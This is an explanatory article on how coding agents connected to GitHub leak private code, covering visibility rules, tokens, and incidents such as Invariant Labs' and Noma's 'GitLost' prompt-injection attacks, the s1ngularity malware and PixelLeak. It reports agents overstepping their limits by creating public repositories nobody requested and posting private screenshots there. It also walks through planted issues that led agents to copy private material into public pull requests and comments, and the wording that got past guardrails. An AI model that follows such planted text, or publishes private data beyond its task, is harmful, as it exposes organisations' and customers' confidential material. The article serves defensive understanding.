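# How coding agents leak private code through public writes on GitHub and similar hosts

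## What can a repository-connected agent read and write, and who sees the result?

A repository-connected agent is a language-model program that holds a credential for a code host, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that stores software projects and the discussion around them. The credential lets the agent read and change source code and post text on the host's web pages. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, sort bug reports, review changes and write documentation. Many firms keep both public and private projects on the same host under the same accounts, so one agent can often read private material and also write where outsiders can read. A public write is any action on the host whose result people outside the organisation can read. If a public write exposes private material to unauthorised readers, this is called exfiltration, whether an attacker arranged it or the agent misjudged who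 could read it.

The details below are GitHub's. GitLab has close equivalents under slightly different names (its pull requests are "merge requests").

### Two repositories at one firm

Suppose a firm called Acme has two repositories on GitHub. The public one, acme/web, holds its website code. The private one, acme/billing, holds its pricing rules and the code that connects to its payment processor. A developer at Acme runs an agent that can read and write both.

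A repository is a project's folder together with the revision history of every file in it. Developers save their work as commits. Each commit is a change to one or more files, with an identifier, an author, a time and usually a short message. A branch is a parallel version of the code inside the same repository, where someone can work without changing the main version. Developers do much of this work on a clone, a full copy of the repository on their own computer. The copy on a server is called the remote, and pushing sends commits from the clone to the remote.

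Two details in GitHub's glossary matter for leaks. A push transfers everything in the branch's history that the remote lacks, so a file deleted yesterday is still sent if an earlier unpushed commit contains it. A remote is an address, which can point to a repository on GitHub, somebody else's copy, or a different server. Git will push a clone of acme/billing to any address where the credential allows writing.

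A fork is a copy of a repository that belongs to another account but that the host keeps linked to the original. A pull request proposes a change for others to review before anyone merges it, with a description and a discussion thread. An outsider who wants to improve acme/web would normally fork it, push a commit to the fork and open a pull request back to Acme. Issues are bug reports, suggestions or questions, each with its own thread. Anybody with an account can open one on a public repository. Comments appear under issues and pull requests, or beside a single line of code. A gist is a small standalone repository for sharing a file or two.

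### Who can read each kind of write

On GitHub, who can read something depends mostly on the repository it is in. According to GitHub's *About repositories*, everyone on the internet can read a public repository, while a private one is open only to its owner, the people the owner has shared it with and, in an organisation, certain members. Enterprise customers can also make a repository "internal", which lets every member of the enterprise read it. Branches, issues, pull requests and comments have the same visibility as their repository. An ordinary branch in the public repository acme/web is therefore public as soon as it is pushed, even if it is never merged, and an ordinary comment there can't be restricted to colleagues.

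A fork takes its visibility from the original repository, and its owner cannot change it separately, according to GitHub's *Forks*. But if Acme made acme/web private, existing public forks would stay public. The original and its forks also share Git data, so a commit pushed to a public fork can stay reachable through the original or other forks after the owner deletes that fork. Gists can be public or "secret". Secret gists stay out of listings and search, but GitHub's *Creating gists* warns that they "aren't private", since anyone who finds the address can read them.

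For the Acme agent, the possible writes come out like this:

| The agent's action | Who can read the result |
|---|---|
| Push a branch to acme/web | Everyone, before any review or merge |
| Open a pull request or issue on acme/web, or comment on one | Everyone |
| Push, comment or open a pull request on acme/billing | People with access to acme/billing |
| Fork acme/web and push to the fork | Everyone; the commits can outlast the fork |
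| Fork acme/billing, if Acme permits it | The fork's owner, acme/billing's owners and teams with access to it |
| Create a new repository | Everyone if the agent makes it public; otherwise its owner and the people with access |
| Create a public gist | Everyone, through listings and search |
| Create a secret gist | Anyone who has or finds the address |
| Push to a remote on another server | Whoever can read that server |
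| Make acme/billing public (needs admin permission) | Everyone |

When an owner makes an internal repository public (the last row), the history and logs of its automated jobs become visible to everyone along with the code, according to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*. Anything an agent prints to a job log in a public repository is also a public write.

An agent makes the same kind of request to comment on the public repository acme/web as on the private repository acme/billing. Only the repository name differs, so very little in the request shows that a comment will be public. Useful work often involves both kinds of repository. Suppose a customer opens an issue on acme/web because the checkout page shows the wrong total, and the fault is in how acme/billing rounds tax. The agent has to read the private repository to find the cause, and the customer is waiting for an answer on the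 public one.

### Three settings, and whose token each one uses

An agent's access depends on its token, the credential that lets a program act on the host with a stated set of permissions.

An assistant on the developer's own machine can usually use the developer's login. When the developer signs in through a browser, GitHub's command-line program, gh, obtains a token and saves it in the computer's credential store or, failing that, in a plain text file, according to GitHub's *gh auth login*. The token has at least the repo, read:org and gist permissions, which the user cannot remove, according to GitHub's *gh auth refresh*. The repo permission covers both private and public repositories, so an assistant that can run gh on that machine can do more or less what the developer can do in acme/web and acme/billing. It can also create gists.

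Some assistants, such as GitHub's terminal assistant Copilot CLI, request approval before they modify files or run potentially dangerous commands. By default, Copilot CLI sees only the folder where the user started it, but that limit applies to files on the disk and doesn't restrict what its token can access on GitHub. Users can also turn the approval prompts off. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents says that people who run the tool in its autonomous mode will typically grant it full permissions.

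A cloud agent runs on a remote server. When a developer assigns an issue to Copilot cloud agent, it starts a temporary environment, edits the code on a branch and can open a pull request. It acts under Copilot's identity, with the developer listed as co-author of the commits. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task can change only one repository and, by default, read only that one. An agent assigned to an acme/web issue therefore could not read acme/billing unless an owner had configured wider access.

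Other cloud agents use the developer's access. One way to connect Anthropic's Claude Code to GitHub is to run a command that copies the developer's gh token to Anthropic. Cloud sessions the developer starts can then use any repository the token can reach, according to Anthropic's setup guide. For sessions on its own infrastructure, Anthropic keeps the token outside the session's machine and uses a proxy to attach it to each request. This makes the token harder to steal, but the agent can still use the access it grants. According to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, pushes and pull requests also use the user's token, and are limited to actions that the user is allowed to take and has authorized the app to take.

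In the remaining setting, agents run without a person starting each task. GitHub Actions, the host's automation service, can launch an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) sort the agents they studied by role. Triage agents label new issues, review agents comment on pull requests, and coding agents implement changes. Agents inside the automated build-and-test process get a command shell and often have access to passwords or keys. Anyone with a GitHub account can trigger many of these agents by opening an issue.

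The agent's token in this setting is normally one that GitHub issues for the workflow run, and it covers the repository where the workflow lives. For agents that must work across repositories, GitHub asks maintainers in its Agentic Workflows documentation to supply a separate token, either a person's or an app's. That token can let a triage bot in acme/web read acme/billing, and a maintainer may add it months before anyone considers what the bot might post.

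According to *About Copilot automations*, GitHub limits these automations to private and internal repositories, and each can act in only one repository at a time. By default, they ignore events from users without write access. GitHub attributes an automation's pushes and pull requests to the user who created the automation. Since August 2026, a comment containing a chosen phrase can also start an automation, according to GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026).

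### Prompt injection

In each of these settings, the agent may read text that outsiders wrote. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an issue on acme/web might describe a plausible bug and then ask whichever agent handles it to paste the main files of acme/billing into a reply "for context".

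The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database as a command. Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules, though people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and may have only asked for a summary of the open issues.

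Malicious text can be hidden from human readers. GitHub's pages never display HTML comments (notes inside a document's markup), but most agents receive the raw text, which includes them. Nakibly and Babo point out that a maintainer and the maintainer's agent can therefore be reading two different documents. They also group the places where such text can appear by who writes there. Anyone can write in issues and pull requests, which the project's own agents read. Maintainers write the README, a repository's introductory file, which visitors' agents read. Acme's agent is exposed both to strangers who post on acme/web and to the README of any outside library it consults.

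### The three conditions for theft

A hostile instruction can make an agent leak secrets only if the agent has secrets and somewhere to send them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) identified the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The Acme agent has all three because it can read private data in acme/billing, read untrusted content in the issues on acme/web, and comment on those issues.

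Willison had expected trouble mainly from users who connect several tools, each supplying one ingredient of an attack. Then two researchers used a malicious public issue to extract private information through GitHub's official connector for AI assistants, and Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this connector supplied all the ingredients by itself. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting tools to a language model.) An agent on a code host needs roughly this combination to do its ordinary work.

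Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison, turns the observation into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it changes state or communicates externally. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions should require human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers changes that send no data out, such as deleting a branch.

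Acme could comply in several ways:

- It could remove A, so that the agent reads only text by Acme's own staff. Meta's hypothetical in-house coding agent works like this, with a filter on who wrote each source.
- It could remove B by giving the agent acme/web and nothing else.
- It could restrict C, so that the agent reads everything but a person checks each post before it goes out.

The first option shuts out the customers whose bug reports the agent is meant to handle, the second leaves the tax-rounding bug unsolved, and the third means a person must again handle every reply. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session if the order of the steps blocks the attack. For example, an agent might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta bases the rule on reasoning about attack paths and reports no trial of it.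 Meeting all three conditions makes theft possible but not certain, because the model still has to follow the planted text.

### Leaks that need no attacker

An agent can publish private code by accident when only two of the conditions are present, private data and a public write. In the earlier example of the wrong checkout total, the agent reads nothing written by a stranger. The developer asks it to fix the total, and it finds the rounding function in acme/billing. It then opens a pull request on acme/web with a clear and helpful description that quotes forty lines of the private function.

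The Rule of Two does not prevent this kind of leak, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats the rule does not address. Meta's in-house coding agent has B and C but no untrusted input, so it complies with the rule, yet it could still publish acme/billing by mistake. GitHub's application card describes the cloud agent's firewall as a guard against both accidental and malicious exfiltration. But the firewall works by blocking connections to unauthorised hosts, and an agent that opens pull requests must be able to reach GitHub. A defence that only screens what the agent reads for hostile instructions would not have flagged the developer's request either.

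## How does private code end up in a public comment or pull request?

The best-documented route begins with a stranger's issue on a public repository. Two security firms have demonstrated it step by step on their own repositories. Invariant Labs did so in May 2025 with an assistant on a user's own computer, and Noma Labs did so in July 2026 with an agent that ran unattended on GitHub's servers. Both firms sell tools against this kind of attack, so they have a commercial interest in how serious the problem appears.

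### Invariant Labs: private facts in a public pull request

Invariant targeted GitHub's official MCP server. An MCP server gives a model a list of operations, such as reading a file or opening a pull request, and performs them with the user's token. In the post that prompted Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025) connected this server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application for personal computers, and used the then-new Claude 4 Opus model.

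Their demonstration account owned a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects and details about the user. The leak went like this:

1. The attacker opened an issue on the game's repository. It read as a friendly suggestion for getting the author more recognition, and it asked for material from the author's other repositories.
2. The owner asked Claude to look at the open issues on the game.
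3. Claude fetched the issues through the MCP server and came to the planted one.
4. Claude followed the planted text and used the same server to read the private repositories.
5. Claude wrote what it had found into a commit and opened a pull request on the game's repository, where anyone could read it.

After Claude read the private files, its context (the text it uses to generate its next action) contained both their contents and the public issue. Nothing in this setup prevented private text from ending up in a public pull request. The token allowed every read and write, so GitHub had no basis for rejecting any individual request.

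The pull request disclosed the name of a private repository, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. None of this is source code, but an agent that can read a README in a private repository can normally read the code there too, so someone could have written the issue to request code instead.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each operation, so the attack works only if the user has turned those prompts off or approves them without reading. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

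Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say the server's code has no bug, so GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching the server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* agreed that everything was "working as designed", but called the example contrived. The researchers also argue that any agent using the server is vulnerable, whichever model it runs. They demonstrated the attack with one model and one application, so the wider claim rests on their reasoning about the design. They say many ready-made injection detectors miss the attack, but give no figures. One remedy they propose is to let an agent access only one repository per session.

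DevClass also mentions an optional filter that a user had proposed on the server's issue page. It would hide issues and comments from the agent unless their author could already push to the repository. DevClass thought this crude because it would also hide many useful contributions. A similar filter is now on by default in the GitHub product that Noma attacked a year later.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates the agent from its output

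GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A maintainer writes a text file with a block of settings at the top and instructions in plain English below. The settings specify the model, the event that starts the agent, its permissions and the kinds of output it may produce. GitHub's compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow.

When the product entered public preview in June, GitHub (2026) suggested using it to sort issues, analyse failed builds and update documentation. GitHub also quoted a customer, Alex Devka of Carvana, who praised it for making changes that span several repositories, so at least some customers value its ability to read across repositories.

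According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't and would abuse legitimate channels. The post lists public issues, pull requests and comments as places where a hijacked agent could hide stolen credentials. GitHub therefore built a subsystem called "safe outputs", which lets the agent draft its writes but never make them.

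The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the server, with read-only access to GitHub. A gateway outside the container holds the GitHub token and passes the agent's requests along. When the agent wants to comment on an issue, it hands a draft to the safe-outputs component, which stores it. Several things happen after the agent has finished:

- Fixed rules check whether the maintainer allowed this kind of write, and how many. A maintainer might permit at most three pull requests per run, for example.
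- Further rules clean the text, removing credentials and links to untrusted sites.
- A second model reads the drafts with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes this as a separate detection job, which can stop the workflow before anything goes out.
- If the drafts pass, another job, with only the write permission it needs, posts them.

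This limits a hijacked agent a good deal. If the settings allow only one comment, the agent cannot use safe outputs to push a branch or open fifty issues. Its container also holds no GitHub token to paste into a comment. But the agent still writes the comment, and the posting job publishes it.

### GitLost: a private README in a permitted comment

*GitLost* (Sasi Levi, 2026) describes Noma's attack of the same name on a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

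MCP Directory's *GitLost*, an article on a site that catalogues MCP tools, reproduces the settings from Noma's public test repository. The settings look cautious, with read-only permissions and a comment as the only permitted output. The model is set to Claude Opus 4.6. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) says that GitHub Copilot processed the issue, but the workflow file is better evidence of what processed it.

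The planted issue was written as a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Its routine requests included one for the README of "testlocal", a private repository under the same account. The workflow started once the issue was assigned. The agent treated every request in the note as part of its task, fetched the READMEs of both the public and the private repository, and drafted a reply. The posting job then published the reply on the public issue.

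The leaked private README contained only a heading and one line of three words, according to MCP Directory. As with Invariant's example, the demonstration matters because the same route could have leaked a file of source code.

The route worked because none of the fixed checks compared the comment with its source. The maintainer had allowed a comment and the agent drafted one, so the draft passed the checks on type and number. The redaction step described in GitHub's *Security Architecture* searches only for the exact values of secrets that the workflow file refers to, which do not include the README. It would also have missed a password stored in testlocal unless the workflow used the same password. The link filter was irrelevant because the reply needed no links, and the network firewall was too because the comment was going to GitHub anyway.

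The remaining safeguard was the detection job. GitHub's documentation lists "scope violations" among the things it looks for, and a private README in a public comment would seem to qualify. But the detection model receives only the drafts, any code changes and the workflow's context. It has no access to the live repositories, so it cannot check whether testlocal is private. Without that information, the reply would look much like any other answer to a question about a README.

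MCP Directory also concludes from the compiled settings that one guard limits which repositories the agent can read and another limits which actions it can take, but neither checks whether an approved comment contains text from another repository. GitHub had anticipated part of this problem in March, four months before Noma published, when it promised further controls based on whether a repository is public or private.

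Much of the press coverage focused on the word "Additionally". Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this leak but failed when the request began with that word. According to Expert Insights, the model refused the same request in isolation, and the extra word led it to treat the request as a continuation of a task already under way. It isn't clear which guardrail failed. MCP Directory blames the detection job, but Levi describes a model that reframed its output instead of refusing, which sounds more like a failure in the agent itself. Levi also found the wording by trying many variations. Models can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so one success doesn't show how much the word mattered.

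### Comparing the two attacks

| | Invariant Labs (May 2025) | GitLost (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop | Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Agentic Workflows |
| What the attacker needed | A GitHub account, to open an issue | A GitHub account, and an issue that someone or something would assign |
| What started the agent | The owner's request to look at the issues | The assignment of the issue |
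| What the victim had configured | A token that covered private repositories, with approval prompts off or ignored | An extra token that covered private repositories, and comments that needed no approval |
| Public write | A pull request | A comment |
| What leaked | A private repository's name, a relocation plan, a salary | A very short private README |

The attacker needs a GitHub account, and something has to assign the issue. Noma therefore slightly overstates how easy the attack is when it describes an "unauthenticated" attacker who only had to post an issue and wait. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. A real attacker would need an organisation that assigns new issues automatically, or a maintainer who finds the issue plausible enough to assign. However, Levi says the attack also worked with other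 triggers.

Each attack needed all three of Willison's conditions: private data, untrusted text and a way to send something out. Access to private data would have been the easiest to remove, because neither task required it. Claude could have reviewed the game's issues with a token for the game's repository alone. In Noma's case, GitHub's default would have blocked that access. Without a separate cross-repository token, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. A maintainer who has added such a token can still restrict a workflow to public repositories with one line of settings, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*.

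This remedy fails when a task needs both repositories, as fixing Acme's tax-rounding bug does. According to *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi described the underlying problem as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. In Noma's workflow, the permissions covered private repositories and the input came from a public page.

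Removing the untrusted text is harder, since reviewing public issues means reading what strangers write. GitHub's author filter removes some of it. On public repositories, the agent's tools by default return only content from owners, members and collaborators, or content that someone trusted has approved. But the filter applies to content the agent fetches. The text of the issue that starts a workflow also goes through a separate cleaning step, which neutralises user mentions, markup and suspicious links, among other things, but leaves a request written in plain English unchanged.

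MCP Directory lists the author filter among the defences that were active when the attack succeeded. But Noma owned the repositories and, according to MCP Directory, Noma itself assigned the issue. The attack is therefore better evidence about the output checks than about how the filter handles a real outsider.

The public write could also have been stopped, with some loss of automation. Invariant's user could have declined the pull request, and Noma's maintainer could have held each comment for approval. Noma recommends restricting what an agent may post in public, particularly in response to an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*.

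### Is GitLost a flaw in the product or a misconfiguration?

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows, as did SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. MCP Directory collected objections from several developers, some of whom had commented on the GitHub issue that Noma used for its test. They pointed out that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The agent could read testlocal because the researchers had created a personal token with access to private repositories and given it to the workflow. GitHub's documentation already told users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. A commenter on Hacker News compared the set-up to giving an automated build access to secrets and then running it on code submitted by the public.

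Noma argues that GitHub had built guardrails for exactly this situation and that they failed. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that there was no fix in code. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. GitHub also did not respond to The Register, which covered the story too, although it knew that Noma was about to publish.

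MCP Directory acknowledges that the researchers chose the broad token, but argues that any demonstration has to set up the condition it tests. On this view, the important question is how many real organisations have connected a similar token to an agent that reacts to public issues. The article guesses that at least one has, but gives no count.

The critics are right that a workflow with GitHub's default permissions could not have read testlocal, so not every organisation using the product was exposing its private code to strangers. For most users, the practical lesson is about how much access their tokens have.

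Still, misconfiguration explains only part of what went wrong. GitHub offers cross-repository reading as a feature and documents how to turn it on. A team that does so is relying on the output checks, which GitHub designed on the assumption that the agent would misbehave. According to GitHub, if a maintainer sets the author filter without listing which repositories the agent may read, the list defaults to "all". An agent with a broad token can then read every repository the token covers unless the maintainer narrows the list.

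The label looks less important in light of Invariant's case, where the user had given a personal assistant a broad token, which is not unusual. The leak followed the same path as in Noma's case, but without the extra token.

Another commenter on Hacker News suggested treating the agent as working for whoever writes to it, with no permissions that person lacks. An agent answering a stranger's issue could then not have accessed testlocal, however the issue was worded. Both products instead let the agent act on text that anyone could submit, using access that the organisation or owner had granted.

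GitHub has since made Agentic Workflows generally available. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the read-only defaults and separate write jobs do not protect workflows where the maintainer grants write permission directly or adds custom jobs.

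## How can pushes, forks, new repositories and gists expose whole codebases?

In the Invariant and Noma attacks, the agent copied private text into a pull request or a comment, so only that text leaked. A push or a switch from private to public can expose a whole repository and its history, including files the agent never opened.

### One push to the wrong repository

Suppose the developer at Acme asks the agent to put the tax-rounding fix where the website team can use it. The agent made the fix on the tax-fix branch in its clone of acme/billing. It adds acme/web to that clone as a second remote and pushes the branch there.

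Git allows this because one clone can have several remotes. Visibility is a setting on GitHub's servers, so Git has no record that the clone's contents are private. GitHub checks only whether the token has write access to acme/web, and it does.

A push sends the commits in the branch's history that the remote lacks. These two repositories share no commits, so Git sends the entire history of tax-fix.

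Say acme/billing is six years old and tax-fix is the latest of 4,000 commits. The fix changes twelve lines, but the push publishes all 4,000 commits. Anyone can then read the current pricing rules, the ones Acme dropped three years ago and the commit messages explaining why. They can also find a payment key that someone committed by mistake and deleted the next morning. The push leaves out work on unmerged branches unless the agent uses an option such as `--all` or `--mirror`, which send every branch.

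GitHub would refuse to open a pull request from this branch because it shares no history with acme/web's main branch, but the branch would already be public. If the agent had instead copied the changed file into a clone of acme/web, it would have leaked only that file.

### New repositories, releases and gists

An agent can also expose private code by creating a new public repository. GitHub's API makes a new repository public unless the request asks for a private one, so an agent can do this by leaving out one field. Agents have sometimes created public repositories that nobody requested. An organisation can prevent its members from creating public repositories.

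Leaks through releases are easier to overlook. A release is a version of the software that a project offers for download, and it can include attached files such as installers. GitHub keeps these attachments outside the Git history, so they do not appear in the repository's file list or in a pull request's changes. Suppose the agent builds a release of acme/web on a machine that also holds acme/billing, and the build bundles private code from acme/billing into the installer. A reviewer who reads every changed file will not see that code.

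Gists can also carry more than a snippet. Leon's *Do Secrets Leak on Public GitHub Gists in 2024?* explains that a gist is a Git repository and that new gists are secret by default. An assistant that posts a long error log will therefore usually create a secret gist, which anyone with the address can read. If the log contains a password and the assistant later edits it out, the password remains in the gist's history. According to GitHub, the owner can change a secret gist to public but not a public one to secret.

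Uber's 2014 breach stemmed from an Amazon cloud key in a public gist. A decade later, Leon searched public gists for leaked keys and found fewer than expected. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) called secret gists "a significant blind spot for leaked secrets" and began telling companies such as AWS and Stripe when it finds one of their keys in a secret gist, so that they can cancel it. The scan looks for known key formats, so it would not detect Acme's pricing rules.

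### Private forks and changes of visibility

If Acme removes a developer's access to acme/billing, GitHub deletes the developer's private fork but cannot delete the clone on their computer. GitHub leaves it to Acme to make sure that former colleagues delete confidential material.

Making acme/billing public is also a write. The request contains no code, only the repository's name and a changed setting, but it lets anyone read and fork the repository. GitHub announces the change as public activity, according to its documentation. The change also disables the repository's push rulesets, which can reject pushes containing certain kinds of file. If Acme makes the repository private again an hour later, any fork made in that hour stays public.

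A firm can also publish more than it intended when it deliberately makes a private project public. Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* describes a common case in which a firm develops a tool in a private repository, makes a private fork for features it wants to keep to itself, and later releases the original as open source. In Leon's 2024 test, commits made to the private fork before the original became public could then be viewed through the public repository. Later commits could not, because GitHub had separated the two repositories.

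GitHub's current page on forks describes the same separation but not what happens to commits made before it. Until GitHub clarifies this, a firm in this position would be safer copying the files it wants to release into a new repository with no history.

### Why deleting the leak often fails

After the mistaken push, Acme would first delete tax-fix from acme/web. But a branch is only a pointer to its latest commit, so the commits can stay on GitHub's servers after the branch is deleted. Each commit has a hash, a 40-character identifier computed from its contents, and anyone who knows the hash can open the commit at its own web address. GitHub shows a banner on that page saying the commit belongs to no branch of the repository.

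A program can guess a commit's hash because GitHub accepts a shortened one, with a minimum of four characters, if no other commit in the repository begins the same way. There are only 65,536 four-character combinations, so the program can try them all.

Forks make the problem worse because they share Git data with the original. Leon committed data to a fork of a public repository, deleted the fork, and opened the commit through the original. In three popular repositories belonging to one large AI company, Leon's team found 40 working API keys from deleted forks. The users had apparently forked the code, typed a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork. An agent fixing a bug in someone else's library follows much the same steps.

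Commits can also stay readable through a fork after the original repository is deleted. A large technology company had published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, and deleted the repository when Leon reported it. Leon could still open the commit through somebody's fork, even though that fork had never copied the changes made after it was created. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes tools for finding such secrets, but GitHub does not dispute the behaviour, which it designed and still documents.

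Attackers often do not need to guess commit hashes, because GitHub publishes a feed of activity in public repositories that anyone can read without an account. GH Archive, an independent project, has saved this feed for over a decade. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched the archive for force-pushes, in which a developer overwrites a branch, often to hide a mistake. A push event with no new commits usually meant someone had moved the branch back to an earlier commit. The event also gave the hash of the commit the developer had tried to remove.

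Brizinov scanned every such event since 2020 and found thousands of secrets that still worked. One was a developer's token with administrator access to all the repositories of Istio, networking software that many large companies use. Istio's team cancelled the token quickly after Brizinov reported it. The scan covered only credentials, so it does not measure how much private source code deleted commits contain.

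In October 2025, GitHub removed commit summaries and counts from push events in its feed (GitHub, 2025), so Brizinov's search for pushes with no commits would now need an extra lookup. The same update made events appear almost immediately, rather than after up to eight hours, which gives a firm less time to notice a mistake before outsiders do. GitHub's own feed now goes back 30 days instead of 90 (GitHub, *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API*, 2024), but that makes little difference to anyone using GH Archive.

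GitHub may remove the commits from its servers if Acme asks. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, its support staff will delete cached pages and pull request references only if the data is sensitive and replacing the affected credentials would not solve the problem. Acme should therefore cancel the payment key and get a new one. It can't replace the pricing rules this way, and they stay just as revealing after a leak.

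Support staff also can't completely remove the commits while a fork still contains them. Acme would have to persuade the fork's owner to delete them, and GitHub won't provide the owner's contact details. If someone had merged the private code into acme/web's main branch, Acme would also have to rewrite that repository's history. A colleague with an old clone could then restore the code with an ordinary pull and push, and an outsider with one could compare it with the new history to see exactly what Acme had wanted to hide.

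GitHub cannot delete some copies. It emails comments and pull request descriptions to people who follow a repository, and deleting a comment does not recall the email. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, collects public repositories with their histories. Anyone may also have cloned the code while it was public.

### The s1ngularity attack

In August 2025 an attacker used new public repositories to steal data on a large scale, with some help from the victims' own AI tools. The attacker targeted Nx, a build tool that JavaScript programmers install from npm, a public registry. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident, the attacker first opened a pull request on Nx's repository with shell commands in the title. An automated check ran the title as code, which let the attacker steal the token that Nx used to publish on npm. This step was an ordinary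 code injection and didn't require a language model.

The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, published the script hidden inside it, which shows how the work was divided:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Start running when someone installed the package | The malware |
| Search the disk for promising files and write a list of their locations | Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, if the victim had one installed |
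| Collect the victim's GitHub and npm tokens and system settings | The malware |
| Open the listed files and copy their contents | The malware |
| Create a public repository under the victim's account | The malware, using the victim's GitHub token |
| Encode everything and upload it as one file | The malware |

The malware started each AI tool with options that turned off its approval prompts. Two of the three versions of the prompt it gave the tools prohibited copying the contents of any files, and none included an instruction to publish anything. In the script, the AI tools only search, though Kurmi's article describes them as taking part in exfiltration. The script took the token from gh, GitHub's command-line program, and then sent its own requests to GitHub, with the new repository's "private" setting explicitly switched off. Strumpflohner instead writes that the upload went through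 gh.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which gives the fullest count, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets published, including over 2,000 distinct working secrets. GitGuardian, another security firm, counted 1,346 repositories and 2,349 secrets, according to *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*.

The AI tools contributed little of this. About half the victims had at least one of them installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and a default limit on which folders Gemini could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. In Wiz's sample of over a thousand victims, the tools located more than 20,000 files, which held fewer than 100 working secrets. The malware got most of the valuable material without AI, by getting the token from gh and reading the system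 settings.

GitHub disabled the repositories at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), they had been public for around eight hours, long enough for the attacker and others to download them. Disabling the repositories did not revoke the tokens inside, and almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later.

On 28 August someone began using those tokens to make victims' private repositories public, with a simple script and no AI. This exposed more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organisations. Over 700 of the repositories belonged to one organisation. Kurmi also reports that attackers forked organisations' repositories into the compromised personal accounts, where a copy could remain after the owner secured the original. GitHub then cancelled tokens in bulk, and Wiz estimates that about 5% of them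 still worked afterwards. Even so, on 31 August attackers used two compromised users' accounts to publish over 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

In this case malware, and later an attacker's script, determined what to publish, so the attack is little evidence of whether an agent would publish a private repository by itself. It does show how much a stolen gh login can expose, and an assistant running on a developer's machine can often use the same login. Wiz thinks the attacker chose GitHub to avoid using servers that investigators could trace.

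The choice also made the leak hard for employers to see, because the new repositories were often under employees' personal accounts, outside the organisation's logs. Wiz contacted over 50 badly affected organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known about the leak until then. A repository that an agent creates under a developer's personal account could go unnoticed for the same reason.

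## Do agents publish private material when nobody attacks them?

Agents do publish private material when nobody attacks them, sometimes in public repositories they create themselves. In September 2026 the security firm Glow reported that developers' own coding agents had been setting up public repositories and uploading screenshots of internal software to them. The developers had only asked for pictures to show their colleagues, and nobody had planted a malicious issue or installed malware.

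Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images that developers at over 300 organisations published in more than 900 repositories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Together AI have also disclosed individual cases involving their own agents. Those cases are much smaller, but each company could examine its agent's work, something Glow mostly could not do.

### PixelLeak: private screenshots in public repositories

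Reviewers of a change to a web page often want before-and-after screenshots. Someone working in a browser can upload them to the pull request on GitHub. Agents usually work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line program, gh, could not attach images until September 2026.

An agent could still put a link to a picture in the description. But GitHub fetches linked pictures without logging in, so a picture stored in a public repository appears, while an ordinary link to one in a private repository shows up broken. Suppose Acme's developer asks for before-and-after pictures of a fix to the refund screen in acme/billing. The workaround Glow describes would go like this:

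1. The agent takes the screenshots, including any customer records on the screen.
2. It finds that it cannot attach them to the pull request.
3. It creates a public repository under the developer's personal account, using the developer's login.
4. It pushes the pictures there.
5. It links to them from the private pull request.

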